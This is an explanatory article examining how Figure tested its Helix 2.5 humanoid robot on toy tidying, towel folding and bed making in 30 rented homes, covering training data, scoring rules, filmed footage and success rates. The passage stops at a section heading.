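# Helix 2.5 in 30 unfamiliar homes: how Figure's household robot test was run and what it shows

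## The September 2026 test and the terms needed to follow it

On 17 September 2026 Figure, a Californian humanoid robot company, announced that its Figure 03 robot had done household chores in 30 homes it had never entered. Figure had rented the homes around the San Francisco Bay Area and had collected no training data in them. The robot, running a model called Helix 2.5, tidied away toys, folded towels and made beds. It completed the whole chore in 237 of 420 trials (56%), according to *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet GeekPark (极客公园).

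Brett Adcock, Figure's founder and chief executive, released the result in a short thread with four hours of video. Adcock (2026) called the ability to work in unseen places the "holy grail" of robotics and wrote that Figure had built Helix 2.5 to find out whether a humanoid can enter a home it has never seen and "immediately get to work". 极客公园 recalled that one of the main complaints about earlier Helix demonstrations was that they always took place in a well-lit show home. A video of a robot loading the dishwasher in one kitchen does not show whether it could do the same in the kitchen next door.

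### Figure, its robot and the Helix models

Adcock founded Figure in 2022 and based it in San Jose. Its first humanoid, Figure 01, appeared in 2023 (Fox, 2026, *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots*). Figure 02 handled more than 90,000 components at BMW's car factory in Spartanburg. The company turned towards the home with Figure 03, which launched in October 2025 (Robotics & Automation News, 2025).

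Figure 03 stands 173 cm tall, weighs 61 kg, carries up to 20 kg and walks at up to 1.2 metres per second, a slow pace for a person. It can work for about five hours. Figure's launch announcement lists features that matter for handling bedding and toys. Each palm has a camera, so the robot can still see what it is gripping when something blocks the cameras in its head. Sensors in the fingertips register forces as small as three grams, roughly the weight of a paperclip. Foam and washable textiles cover the body to protect people nearby.

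Helix is the software that moves the robot. The first version, from February 2025, controlled only the upper body. Figure's *Helix* describes two neural networks. The larger one had 7 billion weights (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and interpreted camera images and ordinary-language instructions seven to nine times a second. The smaller one, with 80 million weights, turned that interpretation into movements of the arms, fingers, head and torso 200 times a second. Figure trained the pair on about 500 hours of recordings of people steering robots by remote control. It reported that the robot could then pick up thousands of household items that were not in those recordings.

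In January 2026, Helix 02 added control of the legs. A third network, beneath the other two, kept the robot balanced and coordinated by updating its commands 1,000 times a second. It had learned from more than 1,000 hours of human motion. In the main demonstration in Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, the robot emptied and reloaded a dishwasher across a full-sized kitchen in four minutes, using 61 separate actions. At one point it closed a drawer with its hip because its hands were full. Figure later showed Helix 02 tidying a living room and, with two robots, a bedroom. In *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy*, the company stressed that the robots had learned the new behaviours "just by adding new data", with no change to the core algorithm.

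However, Figure had trained Helix 02 on recordings from the places where the robot would then work. Eight months later, Figure tried to do without such recordings in Helix 2.5.

### The terms, with one bed as the example

A robot that can make one bed in one particular house is controlled by a *policy*, a trained network that turns camera images and readings from the robot's own body into the robot's next movement many times a second. Training adjusts the network's weights until its output resembles the movements in recorded examples of the chore, so no programmer writes rules such as "pull the left corner towards the headboard". Those recorded examples are the *task-specific data*.

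Before a network is trained to make beds, it can go through *pretraining*, in which it learns from a large, varied set of recordings, most of them unrelated to beds. Helix 2.5 was pretrained on Index, Figure's large dataset of human behaviour. *Fine-tuning* is further training of the pretrained model on data for one chore. The hope is that a network that has already learned from people handling cloth in many rooms will need fewer examples of bed-making and depend less on the details of the one bed in those examples.

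Now somebody takes the robot to another house, where the bed is higher, the duvet is thicker, and one side of the frame stands close to a wall. If the robot makes this bed too, its policy has *generalized*, meaning it has performed a learned behaviour under conditions that differ from those in training. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025), from another robotics company, uses the word in much the same way and rates generalization a bigger challenge for robots than agility or dexterity. Generalization comes in degrees, since a new bed in a new house is a much larger change than a new duvet on the old bed.

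This definition leaves out how often the robot succeeds, which some people think it should include. Nikolai Ensslen, a robotics entrepreneur who criticised Figure's result, holds that a system generalizes only if it works in the new place every time. 极客公园 reported that, by this standard, he judged that Helix 2.5 had not generalized at all. It seems clearer to treat generalization and reliability separately. A robot that makes the bed in a second house six times in ten has plainly carried something over from the first house, but it may not be reliable enough to be useful to the person who sleeps there.

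A *checkpoint* is a fixed copy of a model's weights, saved when training ends. Using the same checkpoint from the first home to the last matters because if engineers could retrain the robot after failures partway through the test, the results would reflect how well they repaired it. *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), a detailed summary from the Korean developers' forum PyTorchKR, reports that Figure used one fixed checkpoint per chore throughout. The three checkpoints all came from the same pretrained model, but each did only one chore.

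The first Helix was more ambitious in this respect, at least on paper, because it ran all its behaviours on one set of weights with no task-specific fine-tuning, as Figure advertised. The comparison is loose, since the 2026 chores are longer and use the whole body. Still, a household robot will need one policy that can do many chores or a way to switch between policies.

*Zero-shot* is the term most likely to mislead. It means "without examples", which here refers to examples from the test homes. Figure's robot had trained on all three chores with data from other places, but the task-specific data did not include the 30 homes or the toys, towels and bedding that the robot handled in them. In the example, the robot has learned bed-making elsewhere, and the second house and its duvet are new to it. The test was not zero-shot in the strongest sense, which would require a robot that had never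 trained on any bed to work out how to make one from the instruction "make the bed".

Figure had already used the term in February 2025, for two robots putting away groceries that neither had encountered in training. Its claim about unfamiliar objects therefore predates Helix 2.5. The new part is that the robot walks around an unfamiliar room and completes a chore with several steps.

### Why homes are hard

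A factory can fix the position of every part a robot will touch, but bedrooms aren't arranged that way. Mattress height determines how far the robot must bend and where its hands meet the duvet. Once gripped, a thin cotton sheet slides, while a heavy quilt bunches up. Lighting changes the camera images, and a white pillow on a white sheet in a dim room has hardly any visible edge. Clutter on the floor leaves fewer places to step. The surface on which the robot folds towels may be higher or lower, slippery or rough. Toys differ in shape and material and can lie anywhere. Figure's *Helix 02 Living Room Tidy* adds that furniture leaves only narrow paths, and that some actions need both hands while others require the robot to free one.

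Much of the research on generalization has avoided part of this difficulty. *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, a report by Tencent's technology desk, points out that most of it used arms mounted at a table, which have a fixed workspace, or wheeled robots, which need open floor to drive and turn. A humanoid making a bed pulls the duvet from one side, then has to walk round and take hold of another corner. If a wardrobe stands in the way, the robot may need a different route or order of work.

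Walking and handling objects also interfere with each other. As Figure explained when it introduced Helix 02, lifting something shifts the robot's balance, and stepping forward changes what it can reach. Engineers traditionally wrote separate controllers for the legs and the arms and ran them in turn, so the robot walked, stopped, steadied itself, reached, grasped and walked again. Figure calls these handoffs between controllers slow and brittle. A robot may also have to lean or turn to find a toy behind a table leg (roboticists call this active perception), which changes both what it can see and what it can reach.

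For this reason, the effects of the differences between two houses interact. A higher mattress changes the height of the robot's hands, how it stands and balances, and its view of the pillows. A policy trained on a single bed has learned these adjustments only in the combination that suits that bed.

### The cost of collecting data in every home

The obvious remedy is to record new data in the second house and train again. This can work, as Helix 02 managed the dishwasher and a 200-hour run of logistics work with data from the places where the robots worked. The expense is easy to justify in a warehouse, where the same robot may do the same job in the same spot for years.

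Collecting training data separately in every home would be uneconomic. In 2025 Figure said that teaching a robot a single new behaviour took either hours of programming by highly trained experts or thousands of demonstrations. Suppose bed-making takes 1,000 demonstrations of two minutes each. An operator would spend about 33 hours in somebody's bedroom to teach that one chore. Three chores in 30 homes would require 90 such collections if every home needed its own data, but only three, regardless of the number of homes, if a learned chore carried over from house to house.

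The 33 hours are too high an estimate for later visits, because adapting a known behaviour should take less data than teaching it from scratch. But even a short visit requires an operator, a round of retraining and some check that the new checkpoint works, and all of this may have to be repeated when the family buys a thicker duvet or moves the sofa. 极客公园 concluded that a household robot that needs fresh data and retraining in every home can hardly become a product that a company simply delivers. 腾讯科技 described the same problem, with each home becoming a new site for collecting data.

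Figure estimates the saving by comparing Helix 2.5 with a Helix 02 policy for the same chore, which was trained on data from the place where Figure evaluated it. 腾讯科技 reported that Helix 2.5 reached similar success with half as much task-specific data and then carried the behaviour into the 30 unfamiliar homes. The company describes this as half the cost of specifying a behaviour and 30 times the range of deployment. Figure measured the halving, but 30 is just the number of homes it rented and doesn't indicate how the robot would perform in others. Counting a home among the 30 also doesn't mean the robot was reliable there, since it failed in 183 of the 420 trials.

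### What to ask of such a test

To judge the result, a reader needs to know what the robot had learned before it entered the first home, and whose recordings it learned from. The reader also needs to know how Figure prepared the homes, who scattered the toys and rumpled the bedding, and what counted as a finished chore. A success rate means very little without those details, which also help the reader consider what it would be like to live with a robot that succeeds 56% of the time.

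You can't tell from the rate alone where the skill came from. Figure credits pretraining on human behaviour, and testing that claim requires a second robot policy that differs only in lacking that pretraining. "Unfamiliar" also needs a closer definition, since a house can be new to a robot while its bed, towels and hallway width closely match ones in the training data. Other companies have also sent robots into strangers' homes, so Figure's result should be compared with theirs, as far as the differences in chores and definitions of success allow.

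## How the robot was trained before it entered the homes

Figure finished both stages of training, pretraining on Index and fine-tuning on each chore, before the robot reached the first of the 30 homes.

### From random weights to three checkpoints

Helix 2.5's weights started as random numbers, 腾讯科技 reports, so before training the model would have produced meaningless movements. Figure then pretrained it only on Index.

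Figure built Helix 02 on a vision-language model, a network that has already learned from images and text to connect pictures with words. Such a model can tell a pillow from a folded blanket before it is connected to a robot, but it hasn't been trained to move either one. 极客公园 explains that Figure then used robot data to teach Helix 02 to act. Figure built Helix 2.5 without the knowledge a vision-language model provides, so whatever it has learned about pillows must come from Index or the later training on beds.

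This choice is slightly surprising because web images and text are cheap and plentiful, but it makes the result easier to interpret. If Helix 2.5 copes with an unfamiliar bedroom, nobody can attribute its success to a vision-language model that had learned from photographs of bedrooms.

The robot may not have learned everything from "Index alone." Figure trained Helix 02's balance network entirely in simulation, using more than 200,000 parallel environments with randomly varied conditions. 腾讯科技 does not mention whether Helix 2.5 kept this network. If it did, the robot learned to stay upright in simulation, and the claim about Index applies only to the networks above the balance network. That would make sense, because video from a camera on someone's forehead shows very little of how that person keeps their balance.

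In the second stage, Figure fine-tuned the pretrained model on task-specific data collected away from the test homes. It did this separately for toys, towels and beds, which produced three policies with different weights. The Chinese news report *人形机器人可“自主做家务”，Figure发布Helix 2.5模型* (IT之家, 2026) accurately describes one base model adapted to three behaviours, but this wording could suggest that one network did all the housework.

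Figure kept the three resulting checkpoints fixed for the whole test, and PyTorchKR adds that the company did not choose them based on the robot's behaviour or success in the homes. Training usually produces many saved versions of a model, and equally good versions score differently by luck. If ten versions would each succeed 60% of the time in the long run, and Figure had tried all ten in the homes with 140 trials each, the best would have scored about 66% on average. Publishing only that score would have overstated how well the robot performs.

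### From Brookfield's homes to a paid app

Figure was planning to train robots on recordings of people at least a year before the test. According to its September 2025 post *Project Go-Big*, developers of language models could draw on Wikipedia, and developers of video models on YouTube, but no comparable store of robot behaviour exists. Figure therefore made an agreement with Brookfield Asset Management, a property investor that owns more than 100,000 homes as well as offices and warehouses, and began recording people in some of Brookfield's buildings.

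Figure also tried to buy recordings, but according to its August 2026 post *Introducing Index*, suppliers could not deliver enough quantity, variety or quality. Four months earlier, Figure had quietly released an app that paid people to record tasks. In August, it renamed the app Index and opened it to the public. The post does not mention Brookfield, so it is unclear whether the earlier recordings became part of the dataset.

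Contributors can film themselves making beds or stocking shelves at work. Customers can also book a contributor to visit and do their chores on camera. By the public launch, people had downloaded the app 264,000 times in 108 countries, and about 44,000 were using it each week. Contributors had uploaded more than 16 million videos and earned a total of $15 million.

All the footage was filmed in real settings and shows the task from the first-person view, according to *Figure正式发布Index* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西. The tasks range from cooking and laundry to changing engine oil and cleaning out cat litter. Figure counts 373 different tasks, 1,146 handled objects and 116 environments in every 1,000 hours of footage. That averages under three hours per task and nearly nine hours per environment, so the footage varies considerably, though contributors evidently film a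 lot in the same rooms.

Figure describes the equipment in much less detail. Koetsier, in *Figure's Billion-Dollar Bet*, says contributors often use body cameras and sensors, but *Introducing Index* names no recording device. With video alone, software would have to estimate where the hands were, whereas a sensor on each wrist could measure their position.

*Introducing Index* also doesn't discuss consent. Contributors choose to record and are paid for it, but a camera worn in a kitchen also captures children and visitors. Figure even suggests recording yourself serving guests in a café. The post doesn't cover the guests' permission or what happens when a contributor wants a recording deleted, though the app's terms may.

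Uploads pass through five stages before Figure uses them:

1. Automatic filters remove videos with technical faults, poor pictures or unsuitable content.
2. Analysts check samples from individual users for deliberate attempts to get around the filters.
3. Software converts each segment into a list of numbers that represents its content, and discards segments too similar to ones already accepted.
4. Quotas for each task, together with automatic grouping of similar videos, keep common activities from crowding out rare ones.
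5. Each remaining recording receives text captions at several levels of detail.

Under these rules, somebody who folds the same towel 50 times adds little to the dataset. The rules also affect how to interpret the most quoted number about Index, its growth rate. In August the app was processing 30 minutes of uploaded video every second, or 43,200 hours a day. By the September test, the rate was about 35 minutes every second, or 50,400 hours a day, according to 腾讯科技. Figure calls this new human experience. If the September rate counts uploads, as the August one does, the usable dataset grows more slowly than that. Figure has not said what share of the video passes the filters.

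The number of contributors grew much faster than the footage. Koetsier (2026), in *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump*, reports that the app had more than 115,000 weekly users in September. The average weekly upload per weekly user therefore fell from about seven hours to three, perhaps because newcomers record less than the early enthusiasts. Koetsier also writes that the investment paid off within a month, but that month is counted from the public launch, and the collection had been running since the spring.

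### How a person's movements can train a robot

A robot cannot simply replay a recording of a person, because its body is different. Figure argued in *Project Go-Big* that humanoids have an advantage here, because their viewpoint and limb movements resemble ours. A camera in a humanoid's head looks down on two hands from roughly human eye level. An arm bolted to a table lacks this view, and footage of someone walking around a bed would be of little use to it.

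Suppose a man folds a towel with a camera on his head. The video shows him bringing two corners to the other two. If software also tracks his head and hands, it can work out where each hand is relative to his head at every moment. The software then calculates which joint angles would bring the robot's hand to the same point, a conversion engineers call *retargeting*. This is necessary because the robot's arms are a different length, so copying the angle of his elbow would put its hand in the wrong place.

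After retargeting, the recording pairs each camera image with the hand movement that came next, in much the same form as a recording of a robot. Training adjusts the network until it can predict the movement from the image, including for millions of towels, plates and shirts that no robot has touched.

Video of human hands does not record the forces at the joints or the sensation of touch, and it cannot show the limits of a particular robot's motors, as O'Shei (2026) points out in *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data*. The man in the example can feel whether he has picked up one layer of cloth or two, but his video may look the same in both cases.

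The mismatch extends to the robot's sensors. Helix 02 used data from palm cameras and fingertip sensors, and people have no cameras in their palms. If Helix 2.5 uses the same inputs, some of them were probably absent from its training until fine-tuning, so it could learn to use them only from the task-specific data.

Retargeting is one way to use such footage, but a network can also learn by predicting how a video will continue or by matching scenes to their captions. It would then learn how cloth falls and the usual order of steps in a task, and would learn the robot's commands later from the task-specific data. *Introducing Index* explains how Figure filters and captions the videos but not how it turns them into training examples, so outsiders cannot tell which approach, or combination of approaches, produced Helix 2.5.

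In an early result from *Project Go-Big*, Figure trained Helix to walk through cluttered rooms using only first-person human video, with no robot demonstrations. When told to go to the fridge, the robot found its way there, though Figure published no success rate. Walking was easier to transfer from human video than handling towels, because the network only had to set the robot's forward, sideways and turning speeds. The motion of a camera on a person's head shows these speeds fairly directly. A video of fingers on a duvet is harder to translate into commands for a robot's fingers, which may be why Helix 2.5 still needed separate training for each chore.

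### How much practice 1.90% could represent

Figure's examples of what contributors can record include beds and laundry, so Index was bound to contain some of the behaviour in the test. Figure says that none of the three chores made up more than 1.90% of the pretraining data, as 腾讯科技 and 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) both report. Even if all three had reached that ceiling, more than 94% of the data would have shown something else, so Figure evidently did not build Index around its test.

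A small share of a very large dataset can still be a lot of practice. Figure has not published the total number of hours in Index, or the number it used for Helix 2.5. The published figures for August allow some rough estimates of the total:

| Assumption about Index | Total hours | 1.90% of the total |
|---|---:|---:|
| 16 million videos averaging one minute | about 267,000 | about 5,100 hours |
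| 16 million videos averaging five minutes | about 1.3 million | about 25,000 hours |
| 120 days of uploads at the August rate, with nothing discarded | about 5.2 million | about 98,000 hours |

The figure in the last row is almost certainly too high, because the app began with no users and the filters remove some of what users upload. But the smaller figures are large too. If Index held only about 26,300 hours, 1.90% of it would equal the 500 hours of robot recordings used to train the first Helix. By August, the app was taking in that many hours of recordings every 15 hours.

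The comparison somewhat overstates the value of the human data, since a robot learns more from an hour of a robot folding towels than from an hour of a person doing it. Other companies' datasets suggest that the larger totals are at least realistic. The chipmaker NVIDIA holds a million hours of human recordings with head and hand tracking, O'Shei reports, and released a tenth of them in November 2026. At the August rate, Figure's app would receive a million hours of raw video in 23 days.

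The chores may also have been better represented than most. With 373 tasks in every 1,000 hours, the average task accounts for about 0.27% of the footage, so a chore near the 1.90% ceiling would have around seven times the average. The percentage also depends on how Figure defined the chores. A narrow definition would leave out folding a T-shirt, which resembles folding a towel, and putting shopping in a bag, which resembles putting toys in a basket. Pretraining is meant to draw on such related activities, so their presence is not a flaw in the test, but the 1.90% figure is not evidence that the model had little relevant practice.

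### No local data, no tuning, and perhaps no maps

According to Figure, the robot worked in the 30 homes without local data or tuning. Adcock wrote that it was working "without any new training". 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) gives Figure's fuller English wording, which rules out "collection, fine-tuning, or adaptation" for any of the environments or the objects the robot handled. These statements do not establish that the robot had no maps of the homes.

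That rules out steering the robot through a practice run in the bedroom and training on the recording, or switching to a different checkpoint for a house with high beds. The robot could still correct itself during a trial. When it stepped back from a bed and tried again from another position, it was responding to new camera images with the same weights.

Neither Adcock's thread nor the wording that 智东西 quotes mentions maps, meaning stored plans of a home that show where the walls and furniture are. A ban on collecting data would presumably exclude a map made by scanning the house beforehand. It would not exclude one that the robot built as it walked around, or an operator telling it which way the sofa was. The navigation experiment in *Project Go-Big* went straight from camera images to walking commands, so Figure has at least one method that may need no map. The claim that the company used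 no map of any kind in the 30 homes is still a guess.

The restrictions would also have allowed Figure to train in homes very similar to the test homes. Reports of the company's write-up do not give the number or locations of the other places that supplied the task-specific data. Adapting to 30 real bedrooms would be much harder for a policy trained on beds in one laboratory than for one trained in, for example, 100 rented homes around San Francisco, yet both would fit the description "no local data".

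腾讯科技 and 智东西 also do not say how many hours of task-specific data were used, only that it was half as much as for Helix 02. They do not say whether operators produced all of it by steering robots, as for the first Helix, or whether some came from people doing the chores themselves. Without these details, nobody outside the company can estimate what it would cost to teach the robot a fourth chore.

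Both outlets also leave out the size of the model, although they report that Figure held it constant in its scaling experiments. The computing power used to train Helix 2.5 is also unclear. Several reports mention a $3.5 billion commitment for training Helix, but 极客公园 specifies that this is an agreement with the data-centre company Nscale for machines that will start to come into service in the second half of 2027. Figure therefore cannot have used them to train the model it took into the 30 homes.

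## How the homes, chores and scoring were set up

Figure had fixed the checkpoints in advance, but it still had to choose the homes, the objects and the rule for when a chore was finished. Each choice can change the same robot's success rate by ten percentage points or more.

### Renting the homes

Figure rented the homes, so it evidently picked them itself. Neither Adcock's thread nor the longer accounts by PyTorchKR and 腾讯科技 state how it chose them, how many it looked at, or whether it turned any down because of stairs or a narrow hallway.

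The missing rule could matter a lot. Suppose the robot can barely squeeze round the bed in a third of Bay Area homes and succeeds 20% of the time there, but succeeds 65% of the time in the rest. Testing in randomly chosen homes would give a success rate of about 50%, while a company that skipped the cramped ones would report 65%. This could happen without any cheating, since anyone who has to bring in a 61 kg robot and a film crew will tend to prefer a roomy home with easy access.

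Choosing homes at random from rental listings would have removed this problem, although it would still have left out homes that nobody rents out. Rented homes may also lack an owner's pets and clutter. After watching the film, the reporter for 极客公园 felt that the homes still looked very much like 30 well-lit show homes. That is one viewer's impression, but Figure was trying to answer this same complaint.

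Each home kept its own sofa, bed and folding surface, and 爱范儿 reports that Figure made no alterations for the test. Bed-making would have been considerably easier if Figure had brought the same bed to every home, because the mattress height and frame would have stayed constant. It is less clear whether "no alterations" also rules out small preparations, such as rolling up a loose rug or switching on every lamp.

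### Finding objects the robot had not practised with

Figure supplied the toys, towels and bedding. According to PyTorchKR, it obtained them separately before the experiment and kept them apart from its other materials. 腾讯科技 instead lists the towels among the things that belonged to the homes. This is probably a translation error, because PyTorchKR's list has "surfaces for folding towels" in the same place.

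Figure then had to make sure that none of these objects appeared in the task-specific data. An AI model first searched for overlaps, sparing a person the tedious work of comparing every toy with many hours of recordings. A person then reviewed the result.

How well this worked depends on which objects the reviewer saw. If the AI model passed on only the suspicious cases, any match it missed went into the test. A reviewer who went through all the objects might have caught it. The published accounts don't specify which objects the reviewer saw, or how similar two objects could be before Figure counted them as the same. For example, two plain white bath towels from different shops are different objects, but the difference would hardly matter to a robot.

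Without a check, the robot might have folded the same towels it had trained on, and its success would have been little evidence that it could fold new ones. The check covered only the task-specific data, so the videos people filmed of themselves for Index may well include similar toys and towels.

### Making the mess

Before each trial, people scattered toys over the floor, sofa and tables, put down towels without controlling which way they lay or how crumpled they were, and pulled the bedding out of place. Every trial had its own starting arrangement, 腾讯科技 reports.

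Figure left the toys' starting positions uncontrolled instead of returning each toy to a taped mark before every trial. Fixed positions make it easier to compare two policies, because both face the same problem. But five trials from one arrangement are close to one trial repeated five times, and a policy may happen to suit that arrangement. Uncontrolled positions are better for a household test because a family doesn't leave its toys in the same places each time.

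The drawback is that the difficulty now depends on who makes the mess. A toy in the middle of the rug is much easier to pick up than one under the coffee table. Lucky and unlucky throws should roughly even out over 140 trials, but a habit of throwing towards the middle of the room would still make the test easier.

Figure tested both Helix 2.5 and a *from-scratch policy* this way. The from-scratch policy was a control trained on the same task-specific data but not pretrained on Index. Figure applied the same reset conditions to both, which presumably means that people followed the same instructions each time, since nobody can repeat a random throw exactly. If they knew which policy would run next, they might have made the setup slightly easier for the one they hoped would win, perhaps unknowingly.

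Blinding is the usual protection against this. Both 爱范儿 and 智东西 describe the test as blind, but neither explains who was kept from knowing what. "Blind" may mean that the people scattering the toys didn't know which policy came next, or that the people judging the finished chore didn't know which policy had done it. It may even refer only to the robot, which had never seen the homes.

The people making the mess could easily have been blinded by having software pick the policy after they left the room. Judges could have scored photographs of the finished bed. Blinding anyone who watched the robot work would have been harder, because the from-scratch policy failed more than nine times in ten and a few trials would have revealed which policy was running.

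Even perfect blinding would mainly have protected the comparison between the two policies from bias. If easy homes inflated the 56% success rate, blinding would not have corrected it.

### Running the trials

Figure ran 140 trials of each of the three chores with Helix 2.5 and the same number with the from-scratch policy, 840 in all. The 420 trials with Helix 2.5 average 14 per home. Since 140 isn't divisible by 30, Figure can't have run each chore the same number of times in every home. It could have reached 140 by running two chores five times and the third four times in each home, rotating which chore got four, but the reports don't break the trials down by home. If Figure ran more trials in the easier homes, the overall result would be better than the average across homes.

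In the company's demonstration, as 腾讯科技 describes it, the robot does all three chores in a row in one unfamiliar home. The scored trials were less demanding because each covered a single chore, so the robot never had to finish with the toys, walk to the bedroom and start on the bed.

Figure chose the chores because each combines several classic problems in robotics, from finding objects to controlling the whole body. The company also knew these chores well from its demonstrations of earlier Helix versions. No outsider picked any of the chores in the test.

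| Chore | What varied | What the robot had to achieve | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying toys | Shape and material of the toys; furniture, floor and lighting | All 13 to 15 toys in the basket | 1 minute per toy |
| Folding towels | Size and thickness of the towels; height and friction of the surface | All four towels folded and in the basket | 3 minutes per towel |
| Making the bed | Bedding material; bed height and frame; space around the bed | Two pillows and both blanket corners in the top third of the bed, with the blanket spread out | 1 minute per pillow and per side of the blanket |

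**Toys.** The robot walks around the living room looking for toys, moves its body until it can reach one, picks it up and puts it in the basket. It repeats this 13 to 15 times. Each grasp may be easy, but the robot also has to find every toy, and trials with more toys give it more chances to fail.

**Towels.** In the run that 智东西 describes, the robot opened out each towel and folded it in half, smoothing it as it went. Handling cloth takes small finger movements that are easy to miss on video. Figure's *Helix Learns to Fold Laundry* describes an earlier version of Helix running a thumb along an edge, pinching a corner, untangling towels, and putting one back when it picked up two. That version turned camera images and instructions directly into movements, without an explicit model of a towel's shape. The folding surface also matters, because the whole towel slides on a slippery table when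 the robot pulls one corner, and the cloth catches on a rough one.

To make a bed, the robot has to move two pillows to the head of the bed, pull up the blanket on both sides and flatten it. Reaching both sides usually means walking round the bed.

The standard for a made bed is fairly lenient. A queen-size mattress is about 203 cm long, so its top third measures about 68 cm. A standard American pillow, about 51 cm deep, could lie 15 cm from the headboard and still fit inside that area. The listed conditions also don't require the robot to straighten the bottom sheet or tuck anything in.

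### Deciding whether a trial had succeeded

A trial counted as a success only if the robot completed the whole chore (see also Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*). If the robot folded a towel neatly but left it on the table, that towel failed, and so did the trial, because all four towels had to pass.

This rule makes the score much lower than partial credit would. A robot that puts away 13 of 14 toys would earn 93% with partial credit, but it earns nothing under Figure's rule. The effect grows with the number of items. A robot that handles each item correctly 95% of the time, with independent mistakes, would complete about 81% of trials with four towels but only 49% with 14 toys. So a low score for toys doesn't necessarily mean that toys are harder to pick up than towels are to fold.

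Partial credit would also have been useful alongside the full score, because it would distinguish a robot that misses one toy from one that never leaves the doorway.

Figure also graded the quality of the work. According to PyTorchKR, an appendix to the company's write-up grades folded towels by the distance between corners, and bedding by its position and alignment. Measuring a distance is less subjective than judging whether a towel "looks folded". PyTorchKR doesn't explain whether a towel needed a minimum grade to count as a success, so it is hard to tell how uneven a successful fold could be.

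#### Time limits

If the separate time limits are added together, the robot had 13 to 15 minutes for the toys, 12 minutes for the towels and four minutes for the bed. Most adults would need a small fraction of that time for the toys. With no limit, the robot could have kept trying until it succeeded, and a success after an hour would have counted the same as one after three minutes. A limit based on human speed would probably have turned many successes into failures.

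The published limits don't show whether the robot could carry unused time over from one toy to the next. Suppose it puts away 13 toys in 20 seconds each and then needs 70 seconds for the last one. It has used less than six of its 14 minutes, so it passes easily if all the toys share one limit. But it fails if each toy has its own one-minute limit, because the last one took ten seconds too long. A shared limit is more lenient when the robot has to search for the last toy.

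It would also help to know when Figure set the time limits and other pass conditions. If it set them after watching the trials, it could have placed the limits just above the robot's usual times, which would have much the same effect as choosing a checkpoint after seeing the results. There's no evidence that Figure did this, but publishing the rules before the first trial would have removed the doubt.

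#### Interventions

If a person had to step in for safety, Figure stopped the trial and counted it as a failure. This was stricter than letting someone steady and reposition the robot so it could continue, or discarding the trial as invalid. For example, with 80 successes in 140 trials, the success rate is 57%. If 20 of the failures involved an intervention and Figure discarded them, the rate would rise to 67%.

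However, the overall score combines the dangerous failures that required these interventions, such as a robot about to fall on the bed or on somebody next to it, with harmless ones, such as running out of time with one towel left. The reports give no count of safety interventions, so the 183 failures could include very few or dozens.

None of the accounts mentions an outside referee. Figure apparently rented the homes, made the mess, ran the robot and judged the result. Companies often test their own products this way, and the strict pass conditions are a point in Figure's favour, but an outsider would need recordings of the trials to check the scores.

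### What the four hours of film show

Figure published about four hours of video. 智东西 reports that in one living room, the robot failed to grasp the last object, changed its angle and tried again. When its position didn't suit the task, it stepped back and adjusted its stance, and when making a bed, it walked round to continue from the other side.

These recoveries are evidence that the robot wasn't replaying a recorded sequence, because a fixed sequence would have carried on to the basket with an empty hand. The time limits allowed a minute per toy, which is enough for several attempts. But a few recoveries on film don't show how often the robot recovered. Measuring that would require counting all the failed grasps, including those in unsuccessful trials.

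In the same living-room run, a person handed the robot the basket. The robot filled it and then set it down in a corner of the room, which the pass condition did not require. The handover saved the robot from finding and picking up an empty basket, a small help that an owner who is out at work could not give. It isn't clear whether scored trials began this way. If they did, the handover would not have counted against the robot under Figure's rule about interventions, because it had nothing to do with safety.

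#### Why the film is probably a selection

The four towels in 智东西's description took the robot more than five minutes. If five minutes was typical, Helix 2.5's 87 successful towel trials alone would take about seven and a quarter hours, nearly twice the length of the four-hour film. All 420 trials would fit in the film only if they averaged no more than about 34 seconds each.

One run may not be typical, but the 87 towel successes would have to average less than two minutes and 46 seconds to fit into four hours at normal speed, even with no time left for the other chores. Figure almost certainly left out many trials, sped up the film, or both.

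Four hours of film across 30 homes averages eight minutes per home, roughly enough for one run of each chore. Figure may have included one run of each chore from every home, but Adcock describes the film only as four hours of the robot at work in the rental homes. Viewers can see what the homes looked like and how the robot moved, but they can't work out a success rate because they don't know how Figure chose the runs.

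A complete record would be much longer. It would run to about 70 hours if every Helix 2.5 trial had used all its allotted time, but the real total is probably well below that, since many successes were surely quicker and failed trials may have ended early. Publishing it all would still be practical, and it would let outsiders check the scoring and see what the failures looked like.

#### Whether Figure sped up the film

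Neither Adcock's thread nor 智东西's description gives a playback speed. The living-room run lasted about 90 seconds. If it involved all 13 to 15 toys, the robot spent only six or seven seconds on each, including walking between them. That is suspiciously quick for a robot with a top speed of 1.2 metres per second, unless the toys lay close together. The demonstration may have used fewer toys, or Figure may have cut or sped up the footage.

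The towel run gives a firmer upper bound on the speed-up. If the run was a successful trial and the 12-minute total applied, it lasted no more than 12 minutes, so Figure could have sped up the five-minute video by a factor of about 2.4 at most.

Anyone with the original file could check whether the video was sped up by finding a moment when the robot or a person drops a toy. A toy falling from a 75 cm table takes about 0.4 seconds to reach the floor, or 12 frames at 30 frames per second. If it lands after six frames, the video is running at double speed.

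## What the success rates mean for a household

Helix 2.5 made the bed in about two out of three trials but cleared away all the toys in only two out of five. The counts below come from PyTorchKR's transcription of the chart in Figure's write-up. The last column roughly estimates how far chance could have moved each rate.

| Chore | Successful trials | Success rate | 95% interval if trials are independent |
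|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Making the bed | 94 of 140 | 67% | 59% to 75% |
| Folding towels | 87 of 140 | 62% | 54% to 70% |
| Tidying toys | 56 of 140 | 40% | 32% to 48% |
| All three chores | 237 of 420 | 56% | 52% to 61% |

The total gives the three chores equal weight because Figure ran 140 trials of each, but few families need them equally often. A family with small children might want the toys tidied twice a day, the bed made every morning and the towels folded once a week. If the robot succeeded as often as it did in the test, it would complete about 50% of that family's chores.

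### How much luck could have changed the total

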